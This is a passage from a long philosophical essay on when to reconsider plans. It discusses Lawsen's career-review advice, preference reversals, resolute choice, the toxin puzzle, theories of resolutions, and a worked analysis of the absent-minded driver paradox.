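Career advice from Alex Lawsen turns the case for stability into a rule that people can follow. Lawsen managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. He was talking to Luisa Rodriguez in *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make when pursuing a high-impact career*, an episode of the *80k After Hours* podcast dated 6 September 2023. 80,000 Hours' transcript puts the rule under the heading "Constantly considering other career options". Munn (2024) quotes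 it, in a slightly different order, in the blog post *Rowing vs steering*, which appeared on *The Nonlinear Library*, a podcast of blog posts read out by text-to-speech.

Lawsen's rule is to look seriously at the options, choose "the thing that seems best for some fixed period of time", and consider other options when the period ends. Rodriguez had just told him that after six or seven years of work she had never held a job for more than twelve months. Whenever somebody suggested a role that might do more good, she felt obliged to consider it, and she often moved. Lawsen says that people who keep moving never get very good at anything. People who stay but keep looking spend time and energy on job applications and feel guilty about the work they are doing.

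Lawsen compares this to rowing alone. A rower faces backwards, so she can't see where she is going. If she tries to hold the map and compass while she rows, she will stay on course but hardly move. Another rower points the boat in roughly the right direction, rows hard for a minute, stops to check, and rows hard again. She drifts a little but gets there sooner. Lawsen adds that someone who concentrates on her job probably also learns more about how well she is doing at it, which gives her better evidence for the next review.

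In Bratman's terms, the rule starts as a policy, since a person adopts it deliberately. It has to become a habit to be useful, and *Rowing vs steering* warns that it fails if old habits take over once the rowing starts. Lawsen defends it in the way the two-tier test requires, claiming that having the policy is best in expectation, not that every term will turn out well. If she passes up a better job in the middle of a term, that may be a loss, but it is the same kind of loss as the biologist's in April.

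The rule has exceptions too. Lawsen treats the term as a "strong default" and tells people who suggest something else that they will have to work hard to make him even think about it. Munn's version is stricter, because one doesn't consider during the term whether the direction is wrong, but he still advises changing course after something drastic, like being hit by a car or winning the lottery. He also recommends setting the conditions for a review in advance and continuing to collect information for it during the term.

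Lawsen can also imagine some people treating the term as a promise they won't break, even if making it was a mistake. This sounds like the rule-worship Smart objected to, but Lawsen has in mind people who would otherwise stay in the job and feel guilty about it. Rodriguez says that her low opinion of herself made the difference between her own job and any new one look larger than it was. Someone who knows this about herself has a special reason to distrust her judgement when a new job seems obviously better, so even Bratman's restricted test could allow her to keep to the term.

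The evidence for the rule is Lawsen's experience and what he has seen in the people he advised, and he expects that it won't suit everyone. The rule also lets other people plan around a term if they know its dates, an advantage he doesn't mention. If the biologist tells her technician that she won't compare projects again before the end of June, he can turn down a job that starts in April without worrying, and he knows when to ask what she has decided.

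## The case for holding to a plan when judgement shifts

Suppose someone can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, and values any reward she has to wait for at half its size, however long the wait. Today she has to wait for both, so the 10 is worth 5 to her and the 15 is worth 7.5, and she plans to hold out for the 15. Tomorrow she can have the 10 at once, so it will be worth 10 to her while the 15 will still be worth 7.5, and she will take the 10. This is called a preference reversal. She learns nothing overnight, and she can predict the reversal today.

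Impatience alone doesn't cause reversals. Someone who takes 20% off a reward for each day of waiting values the 10 due tomorrow at 8 today, and the 15 due the day after at 9.6. Tomorrow they will be worth 10 and 12 to her, so she will still wait. Strotz argued in his 1955 paper that only a constant rate of discounting like this guarantees that a person who is free to choose again will keep to her first plan. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun cites experiments by George Ainslie and Nick Haslam which suggest that most people don't discount like this, and that their desire for the smaller reward rises sharply just before they can have it.

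Continual reconsideration does badly here. A person who chooses today and doesn't reconsider until the day after tomorrow gets the 15, but if she reviews her choice every morning she gets the 10, because tomorrow is the only morning when she prefers it. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't support the daily review, because it covers only changes of mind that a person trusts in advance. Learning today that she will prefer the 10 tomorrow gives her no reason to prefer it now.

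One could insist that only the ranking she has when she acts counts. Her own later choice is then an obstacle she has to plan around. Strotz thought she could either bind herself or pick the best plan she would actually follow. If she can pay 1 today to have someone lock the 10 away, she should, since that leaves her with 6.5 instead of 5.

### Resolute choice and the argument from results

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), thought she could get the 15 without paying for the lock, simply by keeping to today's plan tomorrow.

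His argument is pragmatic, meaning that it appeals to how well people do. In today's values, the naive chooser gets 5, the sophisticated chooser who pays for the lock gets 6.5, and the resolute chooser gets 7.5. If people with the same options and aims reliably get more by choosing resolutely, it seems odd to call them irrational for it.

But these are today's values. Tomorrow, holding out will be worth 2.5 less to her than giving in, and she may well ask why she should accept that for the sake of a ranking she no longer has. The argument is stronger if the temptation keeps coming back. Suppose she gets the same choice every week and is now looking at the first 10, when she is most tempted. Here is what the next three weeks are worth to her at that moment.

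| What she does | This week | Next week | The week after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait every time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Give in every time | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Give in just this once | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25 |

Even by the values she holds when tempted, always waiting is better than always giving in. Giving in just once is better still, but she will have the same thought next week. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, treats this as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. In Sun's account of Ainslie's view, a recovering addict does better today by relapsing, whatever he will do tomorrow, but he does better overall if he abstains on both days. Each relapse also makes it less credible that he will abstain the next time.

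The philosopher Richard Holton doubts that this is enough to explain how people resist. He argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that a smoker would have to believe both that he will give up for good if he resists this cigarette and that he won't if he smokes it. The second is hard to believe, since many people give up only after several attempts. If one lapse doesn't lead to others, the bottom row of the table is open to her, and the bargaining argument gives her no reason to wait this week.

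### Gauthier and the toxin puzzle

David Gauthier reached a view close to McClennen's by thinking about cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Preference's Progress* sets out one reading of his proposal, on which a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is advantageous to adopt. Each person should become disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and then do so. MacIntosh (2022) contrasts this with the usual theory, on which an action is rational only if it advances the agent's aims. For Gauthier, an action that doesn't advance those aims can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads other people to advance them.

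This reasoning gives an awkward result for threats. Suppose a threat has a 90% chance of gaining someone 10, but carrying it out if it fails will leave her 20 worse off. Making the threat sincerely is worth 7 on average. Gauthier's 1984 theory implied that, since it was rational to form the intention, it was also rational to carry out the threat after it had failed. By 1994 he had changed the test, so that she should act on an intention only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never formed it. She shouldn't carry out the failed threat, because that would leave her 20 worse off. She should return a neighbour's help with the harvest if doing so leaves her ahead, as it may well do.

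A story in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) tests the views of both McClennen and Gauthier. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm, as her spouse, a biochemist, confirms. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. If she has the intention at midnight, she will be paid tomorrow morning, hours before it is time to drink, and she is then free to change her mind. She isn't allowed any tricks, such as hiring someone to force her to drink.

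She would gladly drink the toxin if drinking it earned her a million dollars, since she would be ill for just a day. But she knows tonight that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she can't simply decide to intend to drink it, because a person can't intend to do something she expects to have no reason to do.

On McClennen's account, she should drink. The best plan she can sincerely adopt is to intend to drink and then drink, and a resolute chooser carries out the best plan. She should also drink on either of Gauthier's theories, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than no deal. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing.

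Results can't be the whole case for resolute choice. Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank. McClennen's defender can reply that only people who would drink ever get the money, but a naive chooser could get it too. She might sincerely intend to drink because she fails to foresee what she will think tomorrow. She would collect the million, see in the afternoon that drinking was pointless, and pour the toxin away. She gets the best result of all, but nobody thinks that makes her the most rational.

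The puzzle also differs from the choice between 10 and 15 because her preference stays the same. When she makes the deal, when she holds the vial and a week later, she would rather keep the money and not drink. So one can refuse the toxin and still think it rational to hold out for the 15, as long as one can explain why a shift in preference matters.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she expects to have later. For example, she might decide now to work this evening because she knows that by then she will want to do something else. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution in the face of those inclinations, and distinguishes it from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A man who thinks he should give up meat and has never intended to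 is akratic but not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and gave in each time he saw a steak.

Keeping a resolution can also be unreasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, carrying on is mere stubbornness.

Holton thinks temptation usually changes what a person judges best, so she can't easily resist it by consulting her judgement. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) describes one way this may happen. A person who has resolved not to smoke foresees that she will probably give in. She finds it uncomfortable to believe both that she will smoke and that she shouldn't, so she stops believing that she shouldn't. Holton's remedy, in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, is a resolution with two parts, an intention to act and a further intention not to let anything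 deflect the first. If she doesn't reopen the question, she has no occasion to change her judgement.

Suppose the biologist's screen has worked, and she is now in her December slump. She is tempted by her colleague's offer of a safer project, but goes back to the mutants without comparing the two. She would have judged the safer project better if she had compared them, but she didn't, so she isn't acting against any judgement she has made. If she does compare them, decides that the safer project is better and stays with the mutants anyway, she is acting against her present judgement. Holton defends staying only in the first case. On his view, as Sun reports it, if she has reconsidered and judged the safer project better, she can't use her resolution as a reason to stay, because that would be bootstrapping.

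He justifies leaving the question closed with a version of Bratman's two-tier test, and he offers some provisional rules. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) lists them. Under these rules, it is rational to have a tendency not to reconsider a resolution when one faces the very temptation it was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than it was when one made the resolution. It is also rational to have a tendency to reconsider when the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, when circumstances differ in an important way from what one expected, or when one made an important mistake in the original reasoning.

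Cohen and Handfield object that these rules can conflict. A patient might arrive for a painful operation and find that she fears the pain more than she expected. Her judgement is worse at the clinic than it was at home, so she has a rational tendency not to reconsider. But she has also learned something about her own fear, so she has a rational tendency to reconsider. She acts on a rational tendency whichever she does, so being rational seems too easy. The same difficulty arises for someone who intended to drink the toxin. Her wish to avoid being ill is the inclination she meant to resist, which favours holding to the plan, but by the afternoon her reason for forming the intention has gone, which favours reconsidering it.

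Holton accepts that the rules can conflict and says people have to learn which to favour, and that those prone to self-deception should lean towards not reconsidering. This is sensible advice, but it means the rules alone can't settle a hard case. Cohen and Handfield sketch a different basis for resolve. They think creatures whose temptations vary so much from hour to hour need some capacity to stop deliberating, even when stopping doesn't benefit them, in order to be agents at all.

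### Does temptation spread to the second intention?

Liberman thinks Holton's two-part resolution can't do its job, because whatever tempts a person to give up the first intention, such as seeing a donut in the break room after resolving not to eat them, will tempt her just as strongly to give up the second. Her argument assumes that if someone seems to have a reason to do something, and there is only one rational way to do it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to do it that way.

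1. The donut tempts her, so she seems to have a reason to eat it.
2. She can't make sense of eating it on purpose unless she intends to, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't consistently intend both to eat it and to avoid it, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to avoid donuts.
4. She can't sensibly give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it.
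5. She can't reconsider it while intending not to, except by acting against her own intention. So she seems to have a reason to give up the intention not to reconsider, and therefore to reconsider that as well.

Holton needs something like the first four steps to explain why temptation threatens an ordinary intention, and the fifth uses the same kind of reasoning. A third intention to protect the second wouldn't help, because the same argument would apply to it. Willpower wouldn't help either, unless she had more of it for the second intention than for the first.

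Liberman accepts that people sometimes resist, but she can't find a reason that regularly supports the second intention without equally supporting the first. Holton's rules suggest one. In December the biologist can tell herself that she is too tired to judge the matter. That gives her a reason not to compare the projects tonight, without giving her a reason to think her own is better. This kind of reason also applies whenever someone expects her judgement to shift, which is the situation resolutions are for. The biologist may forget it when the offer is in front of her. Experiments on what psychologists call goal shielding test how well people keep competing goals out of mind.

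Liberman's own proposal is that a resolution combines an intention to act with a desire not to reconsider. People often rationally act against their desires, as when someone who would like to be at the beach goes to work. So the donut eater can reconsider without first giving up her desire not to, and the fifth step fails. The proposal also explains why some resolutions are stronger than others, since desires come in degrees. But if she can rationally reconsider while wanting not to, the desire doesn't rule out reconsidering and is only one more consideration against eating the donut.

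Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, makes a similar point. Liberman thinks the desire will survive because it comes from wanting to be an effective agent, someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can make being an effective agent seem unimportant too, and that effective agents don't keep every resolution anyway. A runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself or burn out. Bruxvoort thinks it helps more to want the goal itself, and that the best protection is to become someone the alternative doesn't tempt. Someone who enjoys running, for example, finds it easier to train for a marathon than someone doing it on a dare. This is good advice for choosing a five-year project, but it comes too late to help someone already in a slump.

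### When she has already reopened the question

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman discusses a case that Holton leaves out. Someone values both a pleasant dinner and the work she does after it, so she has a policy of drinking one glass of wine. Midway through dinner she reconsiders, and she briefly values a second glass more. His two-tier test covers failing to reconsider, so it doesn't settle what she should do now. He thinks stable plans are useful enough to justify a presumption in favour of the policy, but her present ranking would normally override that presumption. Keeping to a policy just because it is a policy would be "policy worship", like the rule-worship Smart criticised.

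He gives two arguments for keeping to one glass. The first is that her general policy has a better claim to represent where she stands, because it organises her life over time, while her preference for a second glass organises only the present moment. The second appeals to regret. She knows she will later regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she doesn't. A person who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge can undermine the authority of what she wants now. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) develops the argument from regret for cases in which nothing relevant has changed except her evaluation.

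Anticipated regret gives a reason to keep to the plan in the wine case but not in the toxin case. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin won't regret it that evening, so she has no such reason to drink it. Anticipated regret also supports holding out for the 15, if she would later wish she had. But regret can be as unreliable as temptation. A person who feels guilty after every holiday can foresee regretting one that she is right to take. Anticipated regret should count for little unless the person has some reason to trust her later view.

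Sun argues more directly that making a resolution gives a person a new reason to keep it, much as a promise does. If you ask a friend why she is doing yoga at six in the morning, "I told myself last night that I would" seems a perfectly good answer, even if she is too sleepy to feel the force of her original reasons. Sun answers Broome's objection about bootstrapping by saying that people create reasons at will whenever they make promises, and that a foolish resolution creates only a weak reason. A better reason can also outweigh a sensible resolution. Someone who resolved to watch one episode and then write can reasonably stay up watching with a friend who has just been through a breakup.

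On this view, a person who resists after her judgement has shifted acts against that judgement. Sun accepts this and argues that doing so can be more rational if the judgement is wrong. That argument does not cover cases in which the tempted judgement is a proper response to something new. Rioux's *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence* approaches these cases through higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well one is thinking. For example, the biologist may have a real new reason to favour the safer project but also know that she gives such reasons too much weight every December.

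In *Guard against temptation*, Gold asks how anyone could be motivated to follow a plan that goes against her present judgement. Gold's answer is intrapersonal team reasoning, in which a person thinks of herself at different times as members of a team, asks what the team should do, and then does her part. If we take the rewards in the weekly table at face value, the team gets 45 if she waits every time, 40 if she gives in only this week, and 30 if she gives in every time. So she waits this week. This is difficult because she has to keep thinking as a member of the team just when her own share looks worst.

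### Calm reviews and delayed changes

These accounts disagree about whether the biologist may stay once she has decided that leaving is better, but much less about whether she should be reconsidering in December. Even Hedden, who rejects rules of rationality that link a person to her earlier self, thinks she should usually not reconsider. In a passage that Liberman quotes, Hedden argues that she has evidence that her intentions are usually sound and that the urge to reconsider often comes from temptation.

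She can therefore schedule her reviews for times when she expects to think clearly. She now holds them at the end of June and the end of December, and the December one falls in the middle of her annual slump. If she moves it to late January, she will have the same results and be in a better state to judge them. In December, she can remind herself that she is only putting the question off for a few weeks. If the safer project still looks better in January, she should take that seriously, because it is no longer just the slump.

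She will sometimes reconsider anyway, so it helps to delay acting on a decision to change. In the example of the two rewards, suppose she has to order the 10 a day in advance. She then chooses while both rewards are still delayed, and she picks the 15. The biologist could arrange with her colleague that any acceptance takes effect a month later and that she can withdraw it until then. Suppose the delay reduces the value of switching from 30 to 28. If her screen has worked, she accepts in December, withdraws in January and stays, which is worth 80. If it has failed, she accepts and leaves a month late, which is worth 28. Her plan is worth 54 on average, 1 less than if she were perfectly resolute and 9 more than if she had turned her colleague down for good.

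Somebody who thinks resolute choice is impossible can still accept this arrangement, because it never requires her to act against her present preferences. It works only if the slump ends before the delay does and her colleague refuses to waive the month. The delay is also bad in emergencies, so she needs to agree in advance on exceptions that let her act at once, such as if the laboratory floods or another group publishes the answer.

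Neither measure will help if the biologist keeps the plan but stops carrying it out. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, describes deciding one morning to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter and reformats his bibliography, telling himself each time that it is only a short break or has to be done eventually. By noon he has written a paragraph and a footnote. He never changed his mind about writing, so refusing to reconsider wouldn't have helped him write more. The biologist could lose all of December this way while believing that she was being resolute. Between reviews she still has to monitor what she is doing, for instance by counting how many mutants she has tested each week.

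## The absent-minded driver: a plan made in advance against recalculation on the road

In the example of the two rewards, a daily review went badly because the person's preferences changed on the day she could take the 10. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man who wants the same thing all night and learns nothing he didn't expect. He still does worse if he recalculates on the way than if he follows his plan.

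The absent-minded driver is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, and he has to take the second exit off the highway to get there. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in the bar, but he can't use any memory aid, such as a mark on the dashboard.

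Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining the seventeenth exit instead of the second, since most people can keep count of two. They add that the driver needn't have forgotten anything. He might remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. They also cite an older interpretation, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation that has to give the same simple instruction to agents who act at different times.

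Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition absentmindedness, a kind of imperfect recall in which someone can reach two positions on the same path and be unable to tell them apart. The biologist is absentminded in this sense when she has lost her notebook and can't count her failed runs. Someone who has forgotten which of two passwords she chose has imperfect recall but isn't absentminded, because the two choices lie on different paths.

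### The plan he makes in the bar

Since he can't tell the exits apart, the driver has to give himself the same instruction for both. If he decides to leave, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he decides to continue, he passes both and gets 1. So if he has to pick one or the other, he should continue, and he knows before he sets out that he will sleep at the motel.

He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit he comes to. He then ends up in the disastrous area half the time, at home a quarter of the time and in the motel a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1.25. A single toss in the bar would average only 0.5, because it would choose between always leaving, which is worth 0, and always continuing, which is worth 1.

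A fair coin isn't quite the best device. Let *p* be the chance that he continues at any exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability *p*². His expected payoff is therefore

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, the highest of any plan. So he should continue with probability 2/3, perhaps by rolling a die at each exit and leaving on a one or a two.

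Isbell proved that anyone who isn't absentminded has a plan without randomness that is at least as good as any plan with it. Such a person's expected payoff changes in a straight line as she shifts probability from one act to another, so she can do no better than choosing one act with certainty. The driver's payoff follows a curve because the same *p* applies at both exits, which makes his chance of driving past both *p*². *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is in general a problem of maximising a polynomial, such as the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*².

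### What he works out on the road

Suppose first that the driver has nothing to randomise with, so he has planned always to continue. He passes both exits on every trip, so half the exits he comes to are first exits, and when he reaches one he gives a probability of 1/2 to its being the first. If he leaves now, he gets either 0 or 4, which is 2 on average. If he continues, he gets 1, so he wants to leave.

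If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit, which is the wrong one, and gets 0 instead of a bed in the motel. He might notice this and reason that if he is someone who leaves on reaching an exit, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first exit and should continue. But if he is someone who continues, he could be at either exit, and the original argument for leaving applies again.

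Letting him randomise doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit and makes the trip 81 times. He reaches the first exit 81 times and the second, on average, 54 times. Of these 135 arrivals, 81 are at the first exit, so whenever he is at an exit he believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs that match these long-run frequencies consistent.

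He now asks whether 2/3 is still the best chance of continuing. Call the new chance *q*, and suppose it will apply at this exit and, if this is the first, at the next one too. If he is at the first exit, he faces what he faced in the bar, so *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by leaving and 1 by continuing, so *q* is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. If he believes with probability α that he is at the first, the whole is worth

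α(4*q* − 3*q*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*q*).

This is greatest at *q* = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at *q* = 0 if that number is negative. With α = 3/5, *q* is 1/3, so after recalculating he would continue one time out of three instead of the two times out of three he had planned.

If he keeps to 2/3, he expects 4/3 at the first exit and 2 at the second, for an average of 1.6 given his present beliefs. If he changes to 1/3, he expects 1 at the first exit and 3 at the second, for an average of 1.8. So by changing, he accepts a loss of 1/3 at the first exit, where he is more likely to be, for a gain of 1 at the second.

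The formula gives 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning that he is certain he hasn't passed an exit yet. Any doubt about that lowers the answer. It would be odd for him to be certain, since his plan takes him past the first exit on most trips. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another way of forming beliefs, dividing the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on that trip. With the plan of 2/3, this puts him at the first exit with probability 2/3. The recalculation then gives 5/12, which is a smaller change, but he still wants to abandon the plan.

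### What the recalculation costs him

The driver will be in the same state of mind at any exit he reaches, so if he recalculates at one, he will presumably recalculate at the other. Here is what happens over 81 trips if each policy's outcomes occur exactly as often as expected on average.

| Chance of continuing at each exit | Trips to the disastrous area | Trips home | Trips to the motel | Average payoff |
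|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never leave) | 0 | 0 | 81 | 1 |
| 2/3 (the plan) | 27 | 18 | 36 | 4/3 |
| 1/3 (the recalculation) | 54 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 4/9 (the plan he would keep) | 45 | 20 | 16 | 32/27 |

With the recalculated chance, he gets home exactly as often as with the plan, but he spends 27 nights in the disastrous area that he would otherwise have spent in the motel. He loses a quarter of the plan's value and does no better than if he had never left the highway.

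The last row is for a driver who knows in the bar that he will recalculate on the road, and looks for a plan he would still keep afterward. If he plans to continue with probability *p*, he comes to the second exit *p* times as often as the first, so α = 1/(1 + *p*). Putting this into the formula gives *q* = 2/3 − *p*/2. He would keep only a plan of 4/9, because recalculating from any other plan gives a probability on the other side of 4/9 and half as far away. For example, a plan of 1/3 would lead him to prefer 1/2, and a plan of 1/2 would lead him to prefer 5/12.

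That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, while the best plan is worth about 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein count a plan as time consistent if the driver wouldn't want to change it at any point where he has to act. The best plan fails this test, and only one plan passes.

### Why this is surprising

A plan usually stops looking good because something has changed, such as the sirens' song or a failed screen. But the driver still values home at 4 and the motel at 1, and nothing tempts him. He has also learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit without knowing which one it was. According to *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, the difficulty is that nothing is new to him except that he now has to act.

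He also seems to be following good advice when he uses his beliefs at the exit to work out the expected value of each option and picks the highest. But someone who has chosen the best plan also shouldn't need to recheck it when he carries it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. The driver can't follow both pieces of advice. For people who remember everything, the two lead to the same acts, because a plan is best for them if and only if it is time consistent.

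In the bar, the driver was certain that he would reach the first exit. Now that he has reached an exit, he thinks there is a 40% chance that it is the second. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show in *The Forgetful Passenger* that a shift like this can be perfectly sensible. Their passenger sits in a car he doesn't control, which leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that he can't tell apart. At the start, he thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of staying on the road to the end. At an intersection, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so the chance is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

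If someone offers the driver a $30 ticket that pays $100 when the car reaches the end, he should refuse it at the start but buy it at an intersection, even though he was bound to reach one. If he buys at intersections, he holds two tickets on trips that go past the first intersection, and only those trips can win. He makes an average profit of $5 per trip.

The passenger has no plan to abandon, so his case doesn't explain the driver's. It does show that the driver isn't simply making a mistake when he gives weight to the possibility that he is at the second exit. The driver's estimate of his plan's value changes in the same way, from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit, so he would accept 4/3 to call off the trip before he sets out but refuse it on the road. Like the passenger, he could have predicted this change. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* describes a new evaluation replacing the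 old one because of a change the driver expected all along, though it concludes that he only appears to be in danger of dropping the plan.

### What the model leaves open

Piccione and Rubinstein think the example shows that the usual way of writing down a decision problem leaves out things that matter when someone forgets, not that people should stop recalculating. A decision tree can show that the driver can't tell the exits apart, but not whether he chooses in the bar or only at the exits, whether he can put off choosing, whether he can change his plan on the way and then change it again, or whether he has a die. None of these details affects what is best for someone with perfect recall, so nobody had needed to specify them.

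The model also doesn't specify whether the driver can remember his plan. He needs to remember that he planned 2/3 to believe that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5, even though he can't remember passing an exit. If he then changes to 1/3, he also has to remember the change for it to apply at the next exit. Rubinstein's chapter *Modeling Limited Memory* calls the model "silent" on both points.

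Another of their examples shows how much can depend on this even without absentmindedness. In a version for the biologist, with invented payoffs, a coin toss determines which of two tubes, A or B, holds a living strain. She learns the answer on Monday but will have forgotten it by Friday, when she has to pick a tube. Picking correctly is worth 3 if the strain is in A and 4 if it is in B, and picking wrongly is worth nothing. She can also stop on Monday and take a guaranteed 2.

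If she has to plan everything before Monday, she should stop if the answer is A, carry on if it is B, and pick B on Friday. This plan is worth 3 on average. But if the answer on Monday is A, she would rather carry on and pick A, since 3 is better than 2. If she can remember "pick A" until Friday, even after forgetting why, she should change her plan, and doing so whenever the answer is A raises her average to 3.5. If she can't remember it, she will pick B on Friday, as she originally planned, and get nothing. The decision tree is the same in both cases. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) compare someone who remembers the choice but not the reason with an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire.

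Some forgetting causes no trouble. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plans and the time-consistent plans are the same for someone who isn't absentminded, as long as she doesn't confuse positions that follow different outcomes of a chance event and that she reached with different information. The person who forgot her password meets these conditions, but the biologist with the two tubes doesn't, because on Friday she can't tell whether she heard "A" or "B".

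Whether the driver has reason to change his plan at an exit depends on what he thinks he controls there. In the recalculation, he assumes that whatever chance he chooses now will also apply at the next exit. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that this is naive if he knows he may change his mind again there. He could instead assume that he is choosing only for this exit and will follow the old plan at any other, which gives him no reason to depart from 2/3. They find some appeal in both assumptions and don't think that either is always right. They question why, under the second, he should treat his change of mind as a single exception when he will be in identical circumstances at the next exit.

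They also describe a situation in which the driver plainly controls what happens later. A program works out what he should do at each exit. Before it acts, he can type Y to accept its answer, or N to erase it and install another program that continues with some fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier exit. By the calculation above, he then expects more from typing N whenever the other program would continue with a probability between 0 and 2/3. This is surprising, because one would expect a rational driver with a rational program to type Y whatever the other program offers. The only answer he would always accept is 4/9, although Piccione and Rubinstein say it is easy to devise a different test that 4/9 fails.

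A more radical response would be to stop maximising expected payoff at the exit. In Savage's decision theory, a person compares her acts across possible states of the world, and her acts don't affect which state she is in. But whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, where he faced the same choice, so "I am at the second exit" isn't a state in Savage's sense. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this response but don't adopt it.

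They say that committing to the best plan made in the bar is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they can't settle what is wrong with the reasoning that leads away from it, and after reading the commentators' proposals they write that they are "still confused about its resolution". Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, call the analysis questionable and deny that there is any paradox, because on their account a driver who re-evaluates correctly at the exit calculates 2/3 again.

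## What the absent-minded driver shows about re-evaluation, and what it does not

Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver goes wrong when he recalculates, because he treats his choice at one exit as if it also settled what he does at the next.

### Choosing for one exit only

Their argument has two premises. Piccione and Rubinstein quote parts of it in their reply. The first premise is that at either exit, the driver can decide only what to do at that exit. The second is that he knows he will reason his way to the same choice at both, because they look the same to him. So he should take his choice at the other exit as given, find the best choice for this one, and check that the two match.

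Let *p* be the chance that he continues at this exit and *q* the chance that he continues at the other. As in the earlier calculation, he believes that he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + *q*), and so at the second with probability *q*/(1 + *q*). If he is at the first exit, leaving gets him nothing, and continuing takes him to the second, where he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*. So *p* is worth *p*(4 − 3*q*) there. If he is at the second exit, *p* is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

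[*p*(4 − 3*q*) + *q*(4 − 3*p*)] / (1 + *q*) = [*p*(4 − 6*q*) + 4*q*] / (1 + *q*).

He can't change *q* from this exit, so only the term *p*(4 − 6*q*) matters to his choice. If *q* is less than 2/3, the term grows with *p* and he should continue with certainty. If *q* is more than 2/3, he should leave with certainty. Either way, he would be choosing differently at the two exits, and he knows he won't. The choices can match only if *q* is 2/3. Then *p* makes no difference to his payoff, so he can't improve on 2/3 by changing his choice at this exit alone.

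This result gives the driver no reason to abandon his plan, but no reason to keep it either, because when *q* is 2/3, every choice at the present exit is worth 1.6, including leaving for certain. If he decided that he might as well leave, he would decide the same at every exit and end up in the disastrous area every night. Since all the choices look equally good on the road, he needs the plan he made at the bar to settle on 2/3. Aumann and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that coordination between the exits "can take place only before he starts out".

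Bad plans can also pass their test. Suppose that on another road the first exit leads to a motel worth 1, the second leads to a swamp worth 0, and home is at the end of the highway and worth 2. The driver should always continue. But if he always leaves, he knows that any exit he comes to is the first. He also expects that if he continued, he would leave at the next exit and end up in the swamp, so he leaves and gets 1. Always leaving therefore passes the test, although it is worth half as much as always continuing. Continuing one time in four also passes, and it is the worst possible plan, worth 0.875.

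This happens because the test depends only on the slope of the curve that the driver maximised in the bar. On the original road that slope is 4 − 6*p*, which also appears in the term above. A plan passes if a small change wouldn't help, even when a large one would. So a driver who re-evaluates this way will keep a good plan if he starts with one, but may never find one if he doesn't.

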